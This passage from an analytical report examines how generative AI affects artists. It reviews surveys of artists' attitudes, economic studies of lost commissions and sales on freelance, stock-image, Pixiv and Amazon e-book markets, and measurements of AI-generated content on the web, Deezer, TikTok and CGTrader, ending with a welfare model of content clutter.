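Artists disagree about whether they want credit for what a model learns from them. Meng and colleagues summarise other researchers' interviews with 20 creative professionals, some of whom wanted their names attached, while others feared that credit would associate them with poor generated pictures. Artists also disagree about who should own a generated picture in their own recognisable style. Forty-one percent of Lovato and colleagues' respondents thought it should belong to the artist, 39 percent to the person who used the model, and 27 percent to the company that made the model.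 Respondents answered a separate question about each option, so they could agree with more than one.

Artists split less clearly over payment than over other issues. Lovato and colleagues asked respondents what would be fair compensation for training on their work, and 51 percent chose answers that involved no payment. The most common answer, chosen by 23 percent, was that they didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either. Another 18 percent would have donated their work. Some kind of payment, such as a flat fee or a share of profits, was the choice of 37 percent, and only 1 percent chose a tax on those who profit. More than half of the respondents were not professionals, and people who don't live off their art can better afford to give it away.

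*When Algorithms Meet Artists* found 137 different combinations of views on threat, benefit, disclosure, ownership and payment among its 252 artists. Eighteen artists shared the most common combination. They thought AI was a threat to art workers but also good for art, wanted developers to disclose their training data, believed that artists should own imitations of their style, and would donate their own work. A licensing scheme that paid every artist a fee would give many of them something they did not ask for, and it would not address the objection to companies profiting at all.

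### Having to prove that work is one's own

Suspicion of AI use adds to the burden on artists who have never used the tools. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that people online now look at art "less to enjoy it" than to work out whether AI made it. A digital artist who had seen others falsely accused and feared the same now records the process for most pieces as evidence. Recording takes time, and artists who don't expect to be accused won't have a recording if they are.

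People who accuse artists of using AI are bound to make mistakes. In the AI Art Turing Test, even professional artists who hated AI art judged only about 68 percent of pictures correctly. Suppose a viewer with that accuracy judges 1,000 pictures, of which 50 are generated, and makes mistakes equally often on both kinds. The viewer would catch 34 of the generated pictures and wrongly accuse 304 of the human ones, so about nine in ten accusations would be false. The real rate is surely lower, because the test used unusually convincing pictures and most people speak up only when they feel sure. But the fewer generated pictures a collection contains, the larger the share of accusations that will be false.

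An accusation of AI use can also be partly right. Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, reports that viewers of the science YouTuber Hank Green suspected him of using AI in August 2026 after he said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase common in chatbots' replies. Green denied reading from a script but admitted using AI for research, which many viewers also disliked, and a fierce backlash followed.

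Luccioni and LaCroix describe the result as contradictory pressure, in which artists feel they must use AI to survive in companies and avoid it to keep their credibility. Several of the queer artists asked for disclosure, which might ease this pressure. One said that anyone who "didn't do all the work" should mention having used AI. But the disclosure penalty gives artists who used AI for a small part of a job a reason to keep quiet, and each concealed use that is discovered gives audiences more reason to suspect other artists.

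## Whether generated work takes sales and jobs from artists

Artists' accounts aren't enough to show how much work they have lost to generative AI, so economists have tracked commissions, sales and uploads before and after the tools appeared. Most of these studies find losses for human-made work, but the size of the losses varies a lot.

### What displacement would look like

Cheap generated content can replace human work. A café owner who would have paid an illustrator $150 for a menu drawing generates one instead, and illustrators who want to keep such clients have to charge less. Lower costs can also create work for artists. A small studio may be able to afford to make a game if it generates the scenery, and may then hire an artist to draw the characters.

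| If this effect is larger | Price of human work | Human commissions and sales | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content replaces human work | Falls | Fall | Human artists leave and sellers of generated content enter |
| Lower costs create demand for human work | Holds or rises, mostly for what AI does badly | Rise | More human artists enter |

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) models a market in which buyers look through pictures until they find one they like enough to buy. Generated pictures widen the choice, which attracts buyers, but if too many are poor, searching becomes tiresome and buyers leave. In the model, total sales can grow while sales of human-made pictures shrink, so growth in a market doesn't prove that its artists are unharmed.

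Ordinary employment figures are slow to show either effect. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* notes that AI may do only some of the tasks in a salaried job, and that employment contracts adjust slowly. Clients on freelance websites buy one task at a time and can stop immediately, so researchers studied those websites first. However, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that they cover only a small part of the labour market.

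### Freelance commissions

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a website for hiring people to do small remote jobs. They compared freelancers offering design, image editing and art with those in other occupations, leaving out writers because ChatGPT had affected them. The two groups' earnings had moved together until April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Over the following year, image freelancers got 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than expected from the comparison group. The average freelancer on the site made around $200 a month, so the loss was roughly $10 a month.

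A good record did not protect image freelancers. Those who had earned more in the past lost more, perhaps because they charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap alternative arrived. Hui and colleagues had no data on closed accounts or work found elsewhere. Their sample therefore leaves out anyone who had stopped using the site by April 2023, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it was.

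Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured demand more directly by counting clients' job posts. They used 1.39 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed freelance platform. Posts for graphic design fell by 18.5 percent and posts for 3D modelling by 15.6 percent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work, which they expected image generators not to affect. The combined fall was 17 percent, and the published version of the paper gives the same figure.

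Both studies use a method called difference-in-differences, and the averages that Demirci and colleagues publish show how it works. After image generators arrived, the average weekly number of graphic design posts per country fell by about 30 percent. Posts were declining across the whole platform, though, and those in the comparison group of data entry, audio and video fell by about 14 percent. If design posts had fallen at the same rate as the comparison group, about 86 of every 100 would have remained. Only about 70 did, which is 19 percent fewer than 86, and the researchers' full calculation gives 18.5 percent. This estimate is right only if design would otherwise have declined at the same rate as the comparison group.

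The 17 percent estimate may overstate the loss of commissions across the platform. Design and 3D modelling rose from 27.6 percent of all posts before the image generators to 30.2 percent afterwards, while the comparison group rose from 12.2 to 13.5 percent. Total image posts therefore fell by only about 1 percent relative to the comparison group. The larger estimate averages across countries, so a country with a handful of posts counts as much as one with hundreds. It also relies on logarithms, which become unreliable when numbers are very small, and audio work probably had only one or two posts per country in a typical week.

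Another analysis of Upwork conflicts with that of Hui and colleagues. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), Jing Liu and co-authors found in 2023 that ChatGPT reduced demand for some kinds of work but found no such effect on image-based work. The freelance evidence therefore suggests that image generators took some work from designers in the tools' first year, but it does not establish how much.

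It is also hard to tell what happened to prices. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* reports that the writing and coding jobs that remained after ChatGPT's arrival were more complex and better paid. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if low-paid jobs disappear. Suppose clients post eight $50 logo jobs and two $500 illustration jobs, an average of $140 a job. If clients generate four of the logos themselves, the average rises to $200, while the total that freelancers can earn falls from $1,400 to $1,200.

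Outside the freelance websites, the evidence of harm is weaker. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) used payroll records and household surveys to compare artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others, results for employment were mixed, and working hours changed more clearly than pay. But the study measured exposure by how much of an occupation's work a language model could do. An occupation with a lot of drafting and correspondence scores high on this measure, while an illustrator who mostly draws may not, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of image generators.

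### Marketplaces for pictures

The best test of what happens when generated pictures compete directly with human ones comes from a large stock image site, where publishers and advertisers license ready-made pictures. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept generated images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It banned generated images of real brands, such as Starbucks or Tesla, because of copyright. Goldberg and Lam used this ban to split 1,841 search terms into 395 for brands, where generated images were not allowed, and the rest, where they were.

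Every picture on the site costs the same. A buyer might pay $30 a month for ten pictures, and an artist would earn $1 for each one used. Since prices can't fall, any displacement has to appear as lost sales or artists leaving.

*Generative AI & Creative Goods*, a talk abstract by Goldberg (2026), gives the latest estimates. Where the site allowed generated images, total sales rose 82 percent relative to the brand searches, but sales of human-made pictures fell 28 percent. The total number of active artists rose 47 percent, while the number working without AI fell 29 percent.

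Suppose a group of search terms had 100 sales a month and 100 active artists. After the change it would have 182 sales, 72 of human-made pictures and 110 of generated ones. Human-made pictures would lose 28 sales, so about a quarter of the generated sales would replace human ones and the rest would be new business. There would be 147 artists, and the 71 working without AI would share the 72 human-made sales, about one each, as before. On these figures the harm fell mainly on people who stopped selling human-made pictures, although some of them may have started selling generated ones instead.

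These numbers are uncertain. The 2025 version by Goldberg and Lam put the rise in total sales at only 39 percent. It also measured sales indirectly, by checking whether each picture had ever sold. The brand pictures are an odd comparison too, since 82 percent of new ones sold, against 24 percent of the others. Artists driven out of the open categories may have moved into brand pictures, which would exaggerate the gap between the two. The researchers got largely similar results with other comparison groups that were less prone to this problem.

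Competition from generated images can't explain the whole decline in human-made pictures. In the 2025 version, output of human-made pictures fell by about 14 percent in the six months after the announcement, before the site accepted generated images. Some artists presumably left in protest or because they expected to lose out. Others may have noticed buyers already using Midjourney.

The effect also depended on the subject. Fewer human artists dropped out of searches that mostly return pictures of people. Goldberg and Lam link this to the site's rule that anyone recognisable in a picture must sign a release, which is hard to satisfy when an AI-generated face may resemble a real person. In some small niches, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

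Human artists also became less active on Pixiv, a Japanese site for manga- and anime-style art, where most people post for attention and some turn that attention into income. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied the October 2022 launch of NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at this style. A month later, 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated but only 4 percent of comics, because the software could not keep a character looking the same in every panel. The researchers therefore compared illustrators with comic artists.

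Illustrators who had been on the site before the launch uploaded 10.1 percent fewer works than the comparison predicted, and those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions uploaded 14.3 percent fewer. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often, which matters because artists build their paying audience from people who follow their work.

These figures measure uploads, not sales, so an illustrator who stopped posting to keep pictures out of training data would look the same as one who lost customers. But uploads fell most among people who drew characters from the franchises that AI users had flooded most, such as a popular game, and fear of scraping alone would not obviously produce that pattern. The most exposed illustrators also began drawing characters from more franchises and avoided the subject tags that AI users favoured. The comparison with comic artists may understate the effect,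 because about a fifth of them also posted many illustrations.

### Self-published fiction

The most detailed sales records are for books. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched the full text of 14,419 self-published e-books to daily Amazon sales from a panel kept by a major publisher. The books were genre fiction, such as romance and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. None disclosed whether they contained AI text. The AI detector Pangram estimated how much of each book was AI text.

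| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of books (%) | Share of launch sales (%) | Share of the best-selling 5 percent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 71.7 | 73 |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1 | 16.2 | 17 |
| More than a quarter | 20.0 | 12.1 | 10 |

Books with substantial AI text sold worse than others on average, but there were enough of them that their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in spring 2026. They also took top places from books without AI text. Among the 25 highest-ranked sampled books in each genre each week, books without AI text held about 88 percent of places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and about 63 percent in those with the most.

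Some of that change would have happened even if no human author had sold fewer copies, because when a fifth of the books in a genre contain a lot of AI text, some of them will reach the top 25. The top 25 are also the highest-ranked books in the sample, not Amazon's bestseller list. Revenue is therefore a better measure of harm to authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the revenue of books released in 2023 and 2025, counting pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale for each book that sold at least one copy. Among books with no AI text, average revenue fell in seven of the eight genres.

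In the paper's sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold over the period while revenue grew only 9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Some of that fall would have happened without AI, because the sample starts with books released in January 2023. The early quarters contain only new books, while the late ones contain three years' worth, many of them past their peak sales. The paper's comparison of launch periods avoids this problem because every book gets the same 90 days.

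The remaining weakness, which Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study has no market unaffected by AI for comparison. Readers might have been spending less on each new book for other reasons, or human authors might have published more. The researchers reply that the one exception, fantasy and horror, is the genre that AI reached last and least, and that books without AI text earned 35 percent more there. This fits their explanation, but it is only one genre, and a rise in the popularity of fantasy would produce the same result.

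Authors do not appear to have reacted as picture-makers did. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) find that authors who were publishing before the chatbots arrived have kept up their output of books without AI and released more books in total. They also estimate that AI books benefited readers only modestly. These findings do not contradict Chakrabarty and colleagues, because authors can keep writing while earning less per book, but they show that lower returns had not yet driven established authors out.

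The books are also relevant to the complaint that AI firms profit from competing with the people whose work they used. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the share of each book made up of rare phrases that appear in a handful of existing books and nowhere on the web. The average was 41.6 percent for bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37.2 percent for self-published bestsellers without any, and 19.1 percent for fiction that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. The two kinds of bestseller differ much less from each other than from the prize books, and shared wording does not prove that any book was copied.

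### Artists who adopt the tools

People who expect AI to help artists argue that these studies focus on those who lose out and overlook those who use the tools to do more. Some users do gain. Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025) summarises research by Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee, which found that image generators made artists more productive over time and that other users sometimes rated AI-assisted work more favourably. On Amazon, the top-earning byline for AI-heavy books took in $1.7 million from eight titles in a year, before Amazon's commission.

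Most of the gain seems to go to newcomers, though. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5 percent of existing creators switched mainly to AI-generated posts, while illustrators who joined after the launch produced about 90 percent of the AI-generated content. These newcomers uploaded an average of 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Kim and colleagues could not identify artists who used AI only for sketches or ideas, so more artists may have benefited than the figures show.

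Working faster also helps illustrators less when their competitors speed up too. If every illustrator can finish a job in half the time and clients order no more pictures than before, the same work needs half as many illustrators, and competition passes much of the saving to clients. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of how Bangladeshi freelancers who use AI understand its effect on their market, notes that these freelancers compete for foreign clients in a market with far more workers than jobs. They have little power to keep the savings from AI.

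Working faster with AI can also lower quality. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI gave professional illustrators quick early progress, but further effort then improved their pictures less. Many settled for a worse final picture to save time.

The benefits may also depend on experience. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research by Teutloff and co-authors on freelance work that AI supports but does not replace, such as programming machine-learning systems. Demand for skilled workers in this kind of work rose, while demand for beginners fell. If illustration followed the same pattern, established artists could do well while students struggled to get started. But evidence from Hui and colleagues suggests the opposite for images, since higher earners lost more.

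### Other causes and short time spans

Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) objects that the job categories Demirci and colleagues studied had begun to weaken months before image generators were released. The Decoder suggests the games industry's crisis as another cause of the decline. The study's comparison group accounts for a slump shared by all freelance work, but a slump in games is a more serious problem, because studios that cut back would order fewer 3D models and character designs without ordering less data entry.

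Hui and colleagues tested for some of these problems. They still found losses when they matched freelancers with similar records and, separately, when they compared image freelancers with themselves in the same months of the previous year to remove seasonal effects. The Pixiv study is even less vulnerable to these problems, because illustrators and comic artists draw for the same audience on the same site, so a downturn in games or advertising would probably affect both.

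The freelance figures are also old. The Upwork records end in April 2023 and the job posts in July 2023, when image generators still made obvious mistakes and few companies had built them into their work. Hui and colleagues found that losses grew over the months they covered. Since then the tools have become much better and cheaper, which should increase displacement, but artists have had time to move into other work, which should reduce it. Nobody can repeat the job-post study in the same way today, because Demirci and colleagues treated video services as work that AI could not do, and AI can now make short films with sound. None of these studies measures displacement by generated video.

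### Forecasts of lost revenue

Trade bodies have given much larger figures for the future. In December 2024 CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for creators, forecast that generative AI would put 24 percent of music creators' revenue and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in a high estimate because its members would receive any licence fees that governments required AI companies to pay. AI companies also have a financial interest in predicting that their tools will enlarge the market.

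Any such forecast depends mainly on how many buyers it assumes will switch, which studies of past sales have struggled to measure. Hui and colleagues made a rough projection for Upwork. If AI could replace every kind of job on the platform to the degree that it had replaced writing and image work, they calculated, the company would lose about $34 million a year out of $689 million, or about a twentieth. They added that the true figure could be higher or lower. If AI replaced a third of the work instead, the loss would be more than six times as large, and the 2023 data do not rule that out for 2028.

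### Measured losses and what artists report

Artists' reports suggest far more harm than measurements do. Jiang and colleagues surveyed mostly professional artists in late 2025, and 54 percent said generative AI had lowered their income. In spring 2026, a survey by the Nikkei newspaper of about 300 Japanese illustrators, designers and other visual creators found that 22 percent had lost income to it in the past year, mostly because companies ordered less, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

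| Evidence | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of image freelancers, Hui and colleagues | To April 2023 | 5% lower |
| Design and 3D job posts, Demirci and colleagues | To July 2023 | 17% fewer, and perhaps much less in total |
| Human-made stock pictures, Goldberg | After December 2022 | 28% fewer sales |
| Jiang and colleagues' artists | Late 2025 | 54% report lower income |
| Japanese creators, Asia Business Daily | Spring 2026 | 22% report lower income |

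The surveys measure the share of people who lost income, while the market studies estimate the average loss across everyone, including those who lost nothing. If 22 percent of artists each lost a quarter of their income, or 54 percent each lost a tenth, the average loss would be about 5.5 percent, close to what Hui and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues' figure is still probably too high for artists in general, given who chose to answer. The market studies probably underestimate current losses, because most of their data are more than three years old.

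Artists may also blame AI for work they would have lost anyway, because a drop in job listings doesn't show its causes. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, a typical country lost about 30 of every 100 graphic design posts. By their method, about 14 of those 30 were lost to the general decline in freelance work and 16 to image generators.

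## How much generated content there is, and what the volume does to platforms

Artists can lose their audience even if they never lose a commission to AI, if there is so much generated content that people stop finding their work. Viewers are also worse off when they have to scroll past more things they don't want. How bad both problems get depends partly on how much generated content people upload and partly on how much of it platforms show to users.

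### How flooding arises

Content flooding starts with the low cost of making content. A half-minute clip from a leading video tool costs about two dollars. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), the May version of a study of Amazon e-books, quotes a company that offers to help people publish a finished book "in under 30 minutes". Someone with a generator can publish almost anything that might earn a few dollars, while an illustrator has to expect a day's pay before spending a day on a picture.

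Platforms that pay by the view or the stream reward quantity. Suppose a platform pays 5 cents per thousand views. Someone who publishes 100 clips that cost $2 each to make spends $200, and makes a profit if just one passes 4 million views, even if nobody watches the other 99. In book publishing, Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is around 250 copies per title, which would be a poor return on a novel that took a year to write.

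Some of these videos find a large audience. Michigan Public (2025) reports on a creator, Garilao, whose channel of AI videos has nearly 600,000 subscribers and nearly 500 million views. Garilao used to mind comments calling the videos slop, but now answers them with a heart emoji and thanks the commenters for their engagement. Feeds commonly treat comments as a sign of interest, so an angry comment may help a clip spread.

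On music services, uploaders can also use software to fake plays. A million plays of one song are easy to catch, but a hundred plays each of 10,000 songs are much harder to spot, and AI generators can supply that many songs.

Recommendation systems add to the problem because they can't predict whether people will like a new item until some have seen it. Suppose a platform shows each new clip to 100 users before deciding whether to promote it, and its users watch 10 million clips a day. These trials take up 10 percent of all viewing if there are 10,000 uploads a day, and half if there are 50,000. The platform could cut each trial to 20 users, but it would drop more good clips by mistake. Newcomers would suffer most, because established artists have followers who will see their work anyway.

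Everyone then has to search harder, but the extra effort affects each uploader too little to make them stop. Platforms could intervene, but Jason Koebler of the technology site 404 Media told Michigan Public that social media companies have held back, partly because they are invested in AI themselves.

The extra volume comes from a fairly wide range of producers, though some contribute much more than others. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 385 self-published authors who kept releasing books with substantial AI text after their first one, and 287 of them published more per month than before. The most productive quarter published about 60 percent of the later AI books.

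### Text on the web and in books

The best measurements of volume are for text, because detectors work well on it and researchers can collect it in bulk. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 through a detector called Open Pangram. Ten percent showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Many pages in the sample were older than ChatGPT, and the share was 35 percent among pages published since its release.

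The 10 percent figure covers the whole web, while the 35 percent figure covers only recent additions. Neither measures what people read, since a random page may have no visitors. The 35 percent figure is less certain, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date and those pages are not typical of the web. The sample leaves out pages behind a login, including much of social media. The detector checked only text, so a page with human writing and generated pictures counts as human.

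Signs of AI were most common on commercial sites. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9 percent of pages on .com addresses, 5 percent on .org and 1 percent on .edu and .gov.

The AI detector Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and most of those must have been false alarms. At that rate, about 90 of the 1,000 pages flagged in July 2026 would be human work. The detector also misses some AI text, which lowers the estimate.

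Pew Research Center checked its results by running 62,370 pages through a second, commercial detector from the same company, and the two detectors agreed on 96 percent of them. Most of the pages were written by people, so the detectors would have agreed on about 90 percent even if their flags were unrelated. If both flagged about the same number of pages, the published agreement score implies that each cleared more than a third of the pages the other flagged. The overall shares they flagged were still close, so detectors are much better for tracking a trend than for accusing a particular author.

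Counts that don't rely on AI detectors suggest the same. On web pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found em dashes, which chatbots overuse, about twice as often as in 2023. Some of the increase may come from people adopting the style.

According to Reimers and Waldfogel, new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, with travel books up ninefold. Their detector found AI text in almost no books from 2022 and in over 60 percent by late 2025. If AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, its share of 300,000 monthly releases would be two-thirds, which is close to the detector's result.

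Official registers did not show this growth at first. The number of new ISBNs, the codes that identify published books, fell between 2023 and 2024 because many people who publish through Amazon never apply for one.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found a much smaller share, but they studied only genre fiction and dropped titles that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million. Reimers and Waldfogel covered all kinds of books, including those that nobody buys, where AI text seems to be most common.

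### Music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on generated music. It counts only tracks that its own detector identifies as made entirely by AI, not songs where a musician used AI for part of the work. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) reports that the service received about 10,000 such tracks a day in January 2025. Deezer published later figures in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

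| Date | Generated tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Uploads other than generated tracks came to about 97,000 a day in November 2025 and 95,000 a day in April 2026. Generated tracks have therefore added to the total, and there is no sign so far that musicians are uploading much less.

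Few people listen to the generated tracks. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same was true in 2026, genuine streams of generated music made up about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

That figure is low partly because Deezer removes generated tracks from automatic recommendations and from the playlists its editors make, so listeners mostly hear them only if they look for them. The share of streams could be much higher on a service that recommended these tracks. According to another Michigan Public report (2025), Deezer also took the songs out of playlists to see how many people would choose them unprompted, because it wondered whether AI music was a new genre with young fans. At that point about 70 percent of the songs' streams were fraudulent.

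Many people have generated music in their collections without knowing it. Deezer (2026) reports that 57 percent of about 53,000 people who joined from other services in October had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. In an eight-country Ipsos survey for the company, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. Even if only 0.3 percent of the songs that people save were generated, 57 percent of people with 280 saved songs would have at least one. The figures show that listeners often can't tell when music is generated, but they are little help in estimating how much of it people play.

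Deezer's head, Alexis Lanternier, told French radio that the service filters 99.9 percent of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show how often the detector flags human music by mistake. If it mislabeled one human track in a thousand, that would be around 90 tracks a day, or more than 30,000 a year. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, so it has some interest in showing that the problem is large.

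The volume also costs Deezer money. ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* reports that the company has stopped storing high-resolution copies of generated tracks. In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete generated tracks that were linked to fraud or had gone unplayed for months.

### Video and 3D models

The most quoted figure for video comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Kapwing, a video software company, opened a new TikTok account in 2026 and recorded the first 500 videos that appeared. It classed 294, or 59 percent, as slop. In an earlier test with a new YouTube account, 104 of 500 videos in the short-video feed, or 21 percent, were classed as slop.

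These are shares of what the platforms recommended, and each rests on one account. The 500 TikTok videos were not a random sample of what the platform shows newcomers, because a feed responds to what the user has just watched. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 4 points, therefore does not apply. An account in another country might have been shown quite different videos. TikTok shows new users popular videos until it has learned their tastes, so the figure is also a poor guide to what long-standing users see. One heading in Kapwing's report gives the share as one in three, which does not match the report's own count.

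The 59 percent figure depends on the definition of slop as much as on the sample. Kapwing describes slop as careless, low-quality material published to attract views or sway opinion, but its staff counted any video with obvious AI visuals, plus low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices. That method would include a carefully researched history video with an AI presenter and miss a careless clip that looked real. The figure is better understood as the share of videos that visibly used AI.

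Kapwing also coded 10,742 videos featured under popular TikTok tags. The AI-generated share was 57 percent for children's videos and about a third for science, health and history, but under 2 percent for fitness, music and fashion. Animation and illustrated explanations are easy to generate, whereas fitness and fashion videos rely on real people whom viewers follow. A parent and a fashion enthusiast could therefore form different impressions of how much of TikTok is AI-generated.

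More complete data are available for 3D models, the digital objects that game designers and architects buy ready-made. CGTrader, an online marketplace with more than two million of them, began accepting AI-generated models around 2025, according to Fortune (2026). CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) reports that AI-generated models made up 17.6 percent of uploads, 2.6 percent of purchases and 1.1 percent of revenue in the year to May 2026.

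People often mistake upload figures for a measure of what users see, and recommendation figures for a measure of what they choose, so the table keeps these measures separate.

| Where | Share of new items | Share of recommendations | Share of attention or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, 2026 | About half | Close to none, by policy | 1–3% of streams, mostly fraudulent |
| TikTok, one new account, Kapwing | Not measured | 59% | Not measured |
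| Amazon e-books, 2025, Reimers and Waldfogel | Over half | Not measured | Much less use per title |
| 3D models, CGTrader | 18% | Not measured | 3% of purchases, 1% of revenue |
| Dated web pages since ChatGPT, Bestvater and colleagues | 35% | Not measured | Not measured |

Generated content gets a much smaller share of attention than of uploads wherever both can be measured. The recommendations column has the fewest entries, although it is the most relevant to complaints about feeds. Platforms have these data but rarely publish them. Deezer and TikTok differ so much in that column that the amount of generated content in a feed clearly depends on the platform's decisions as well as on uploads.

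### What dilution costs musicians

Streams of generated music can lower musicians' pay even if people play their songs as often as before. Many services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to the number of streams, so extra streams make each one worth less, an effect called royalty dilution. For example, if the pool is $1 million and human artists' songs get 100 million streams, adding 2 million streams of generated tracks cuts those artists' share from $1 million to about $980,000.

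| Case | Streams sharing the pool | Pay for an artist with 1 million streams | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated tracks | 100 million | $10,000 | – |
| Service pays for all generated streams | 102 million | $9,804 | 2.0% |
| Service excludes 85% of them as fraud | 100.3 million | $9,970 | 0.3% |

Human artists would lose just as much if people played the generated tracks instead of human ones, since human tracks would then get 98 million of 100 million streams. In either case, the percentage lost equals the generated tracks' share of the streams the service pays for.

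By Deezer's figures, dilution currently costs human artists well under 1 percent of their pay. CISAC forecasts that nearly a quarter of creators' revenue will be at risk in 2028, a figure Deezer also cites. Dilution alone could cause a loss that size only if generated tracks took one in four paid streams. They now take at most 3 in 100 on Deezer, before it removes fraudulent streams. The forecast may also include other kinds of loss, such as advertisers generating a tune instead of licensing one.

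Dilution could be worse on a service with a weaker detector, which would pay for more fake streams, or on one that recommended generated music, which would then get more real streams. Every human artist bears the loss in proportion to their streams. For someone earning $500 a year, a 2 percent loss is $10, so many musicians may never notice it.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's book subscription service, has a similar shared pool, where every new title competes for the same subscribers' borrowing. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the sales lead of books without AI text over AI books was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in the subscription. Genres differ in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best.

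### How people perceive the volume

In a March 2026 survey of 307 US consumers, 49 percent agreed that generative AI had lowered the quality of available content (Gartner, *49% of U.S. Consumers Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse*, 2026). Among Gen Z and millennials, the share was 57 percent.

With so few respondents, the margin of error would be nearly 6 points even for a random sample, and larger for the younger group. People also tend to agree more when asked whether they agree with a statement than when given two sides to choose from. The age difference does fit Pew's findings on paintings and songs, where young adults were the most hostile.

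In Deezer's November 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 54 percent expected AI to lead to more low-quality, generic-sounding music on streaming services, up 3 points from a year earlier. Americans had become more negative on every general question about AI in music, and the share who thought AI was a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37 percent.

People who think average quality has fallen may well be right. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average new e-book on Amazon got fewer reader ratings and fewer stars after 2022, because books with AI text did worse and there were far more of them. Books without AI text held steady. New books can therefore be worse on average while readers still find as many good ones as before, provided the bad ones are easy to avoid.

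### Whether the volume leaves people worse off

Economists have modelled both possibilities. For Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, the central problem is congestion, which they call information pollution. In their model, a buyer's benefit from a work is

*U* = *θq* − *p* − *β* ln(1 + *ηD*)

Here *q* is the work's quality, *θ* is how much the buyer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. *D* is the amount of AI content in the market, *η* is a scaling factor, and *β* is how much the clutter bothers the buyer. Because of the logarithm, each increase in clutter hurts less than the one before.

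Suppose a film is worth 5 units to a viewer and costs 3, so the viewer gains 2. Cheap AI production then lowers the price to 2.5 and adds films to the market until *ηD* reaches 9, which makes the logarithm about 2.3.

| Sensitivity to clutter (*β*) | Cost of clutter | Viewer's benefit | Compared with 2 units before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.27 | Better off |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.35 | Worse off |
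| 1.2 | 2.76 | −0.26 | Stops buying |

Zhang and Zhang argue that cheaper AI production raises total welfare when *β* is below some level but lowers it above that level, even though prices fall. In their simulations, welfare rose steadily with AI use when *β* was 0.5, but fell sharply with further expansion once *β* reached 2.5. They recommend a Pigouvian tax on the volume of AI output.

The result depends on Zhang and Zhang's untested assumption that clutter imposes a cost, and they have no measurement of *β* for any real platform. Their formula also applies the cost equally to every buyer, however good the filters are. A service that keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations, as Deezer does, would have much less clutter for the same number of uploads.

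The opposing view is that bad items do little harm because people ignore them, and that a few of the new ones turn out to be good. Quality is hard to predict in creative work, so if 1,000 more people publish novels, a handful may write something readers love.

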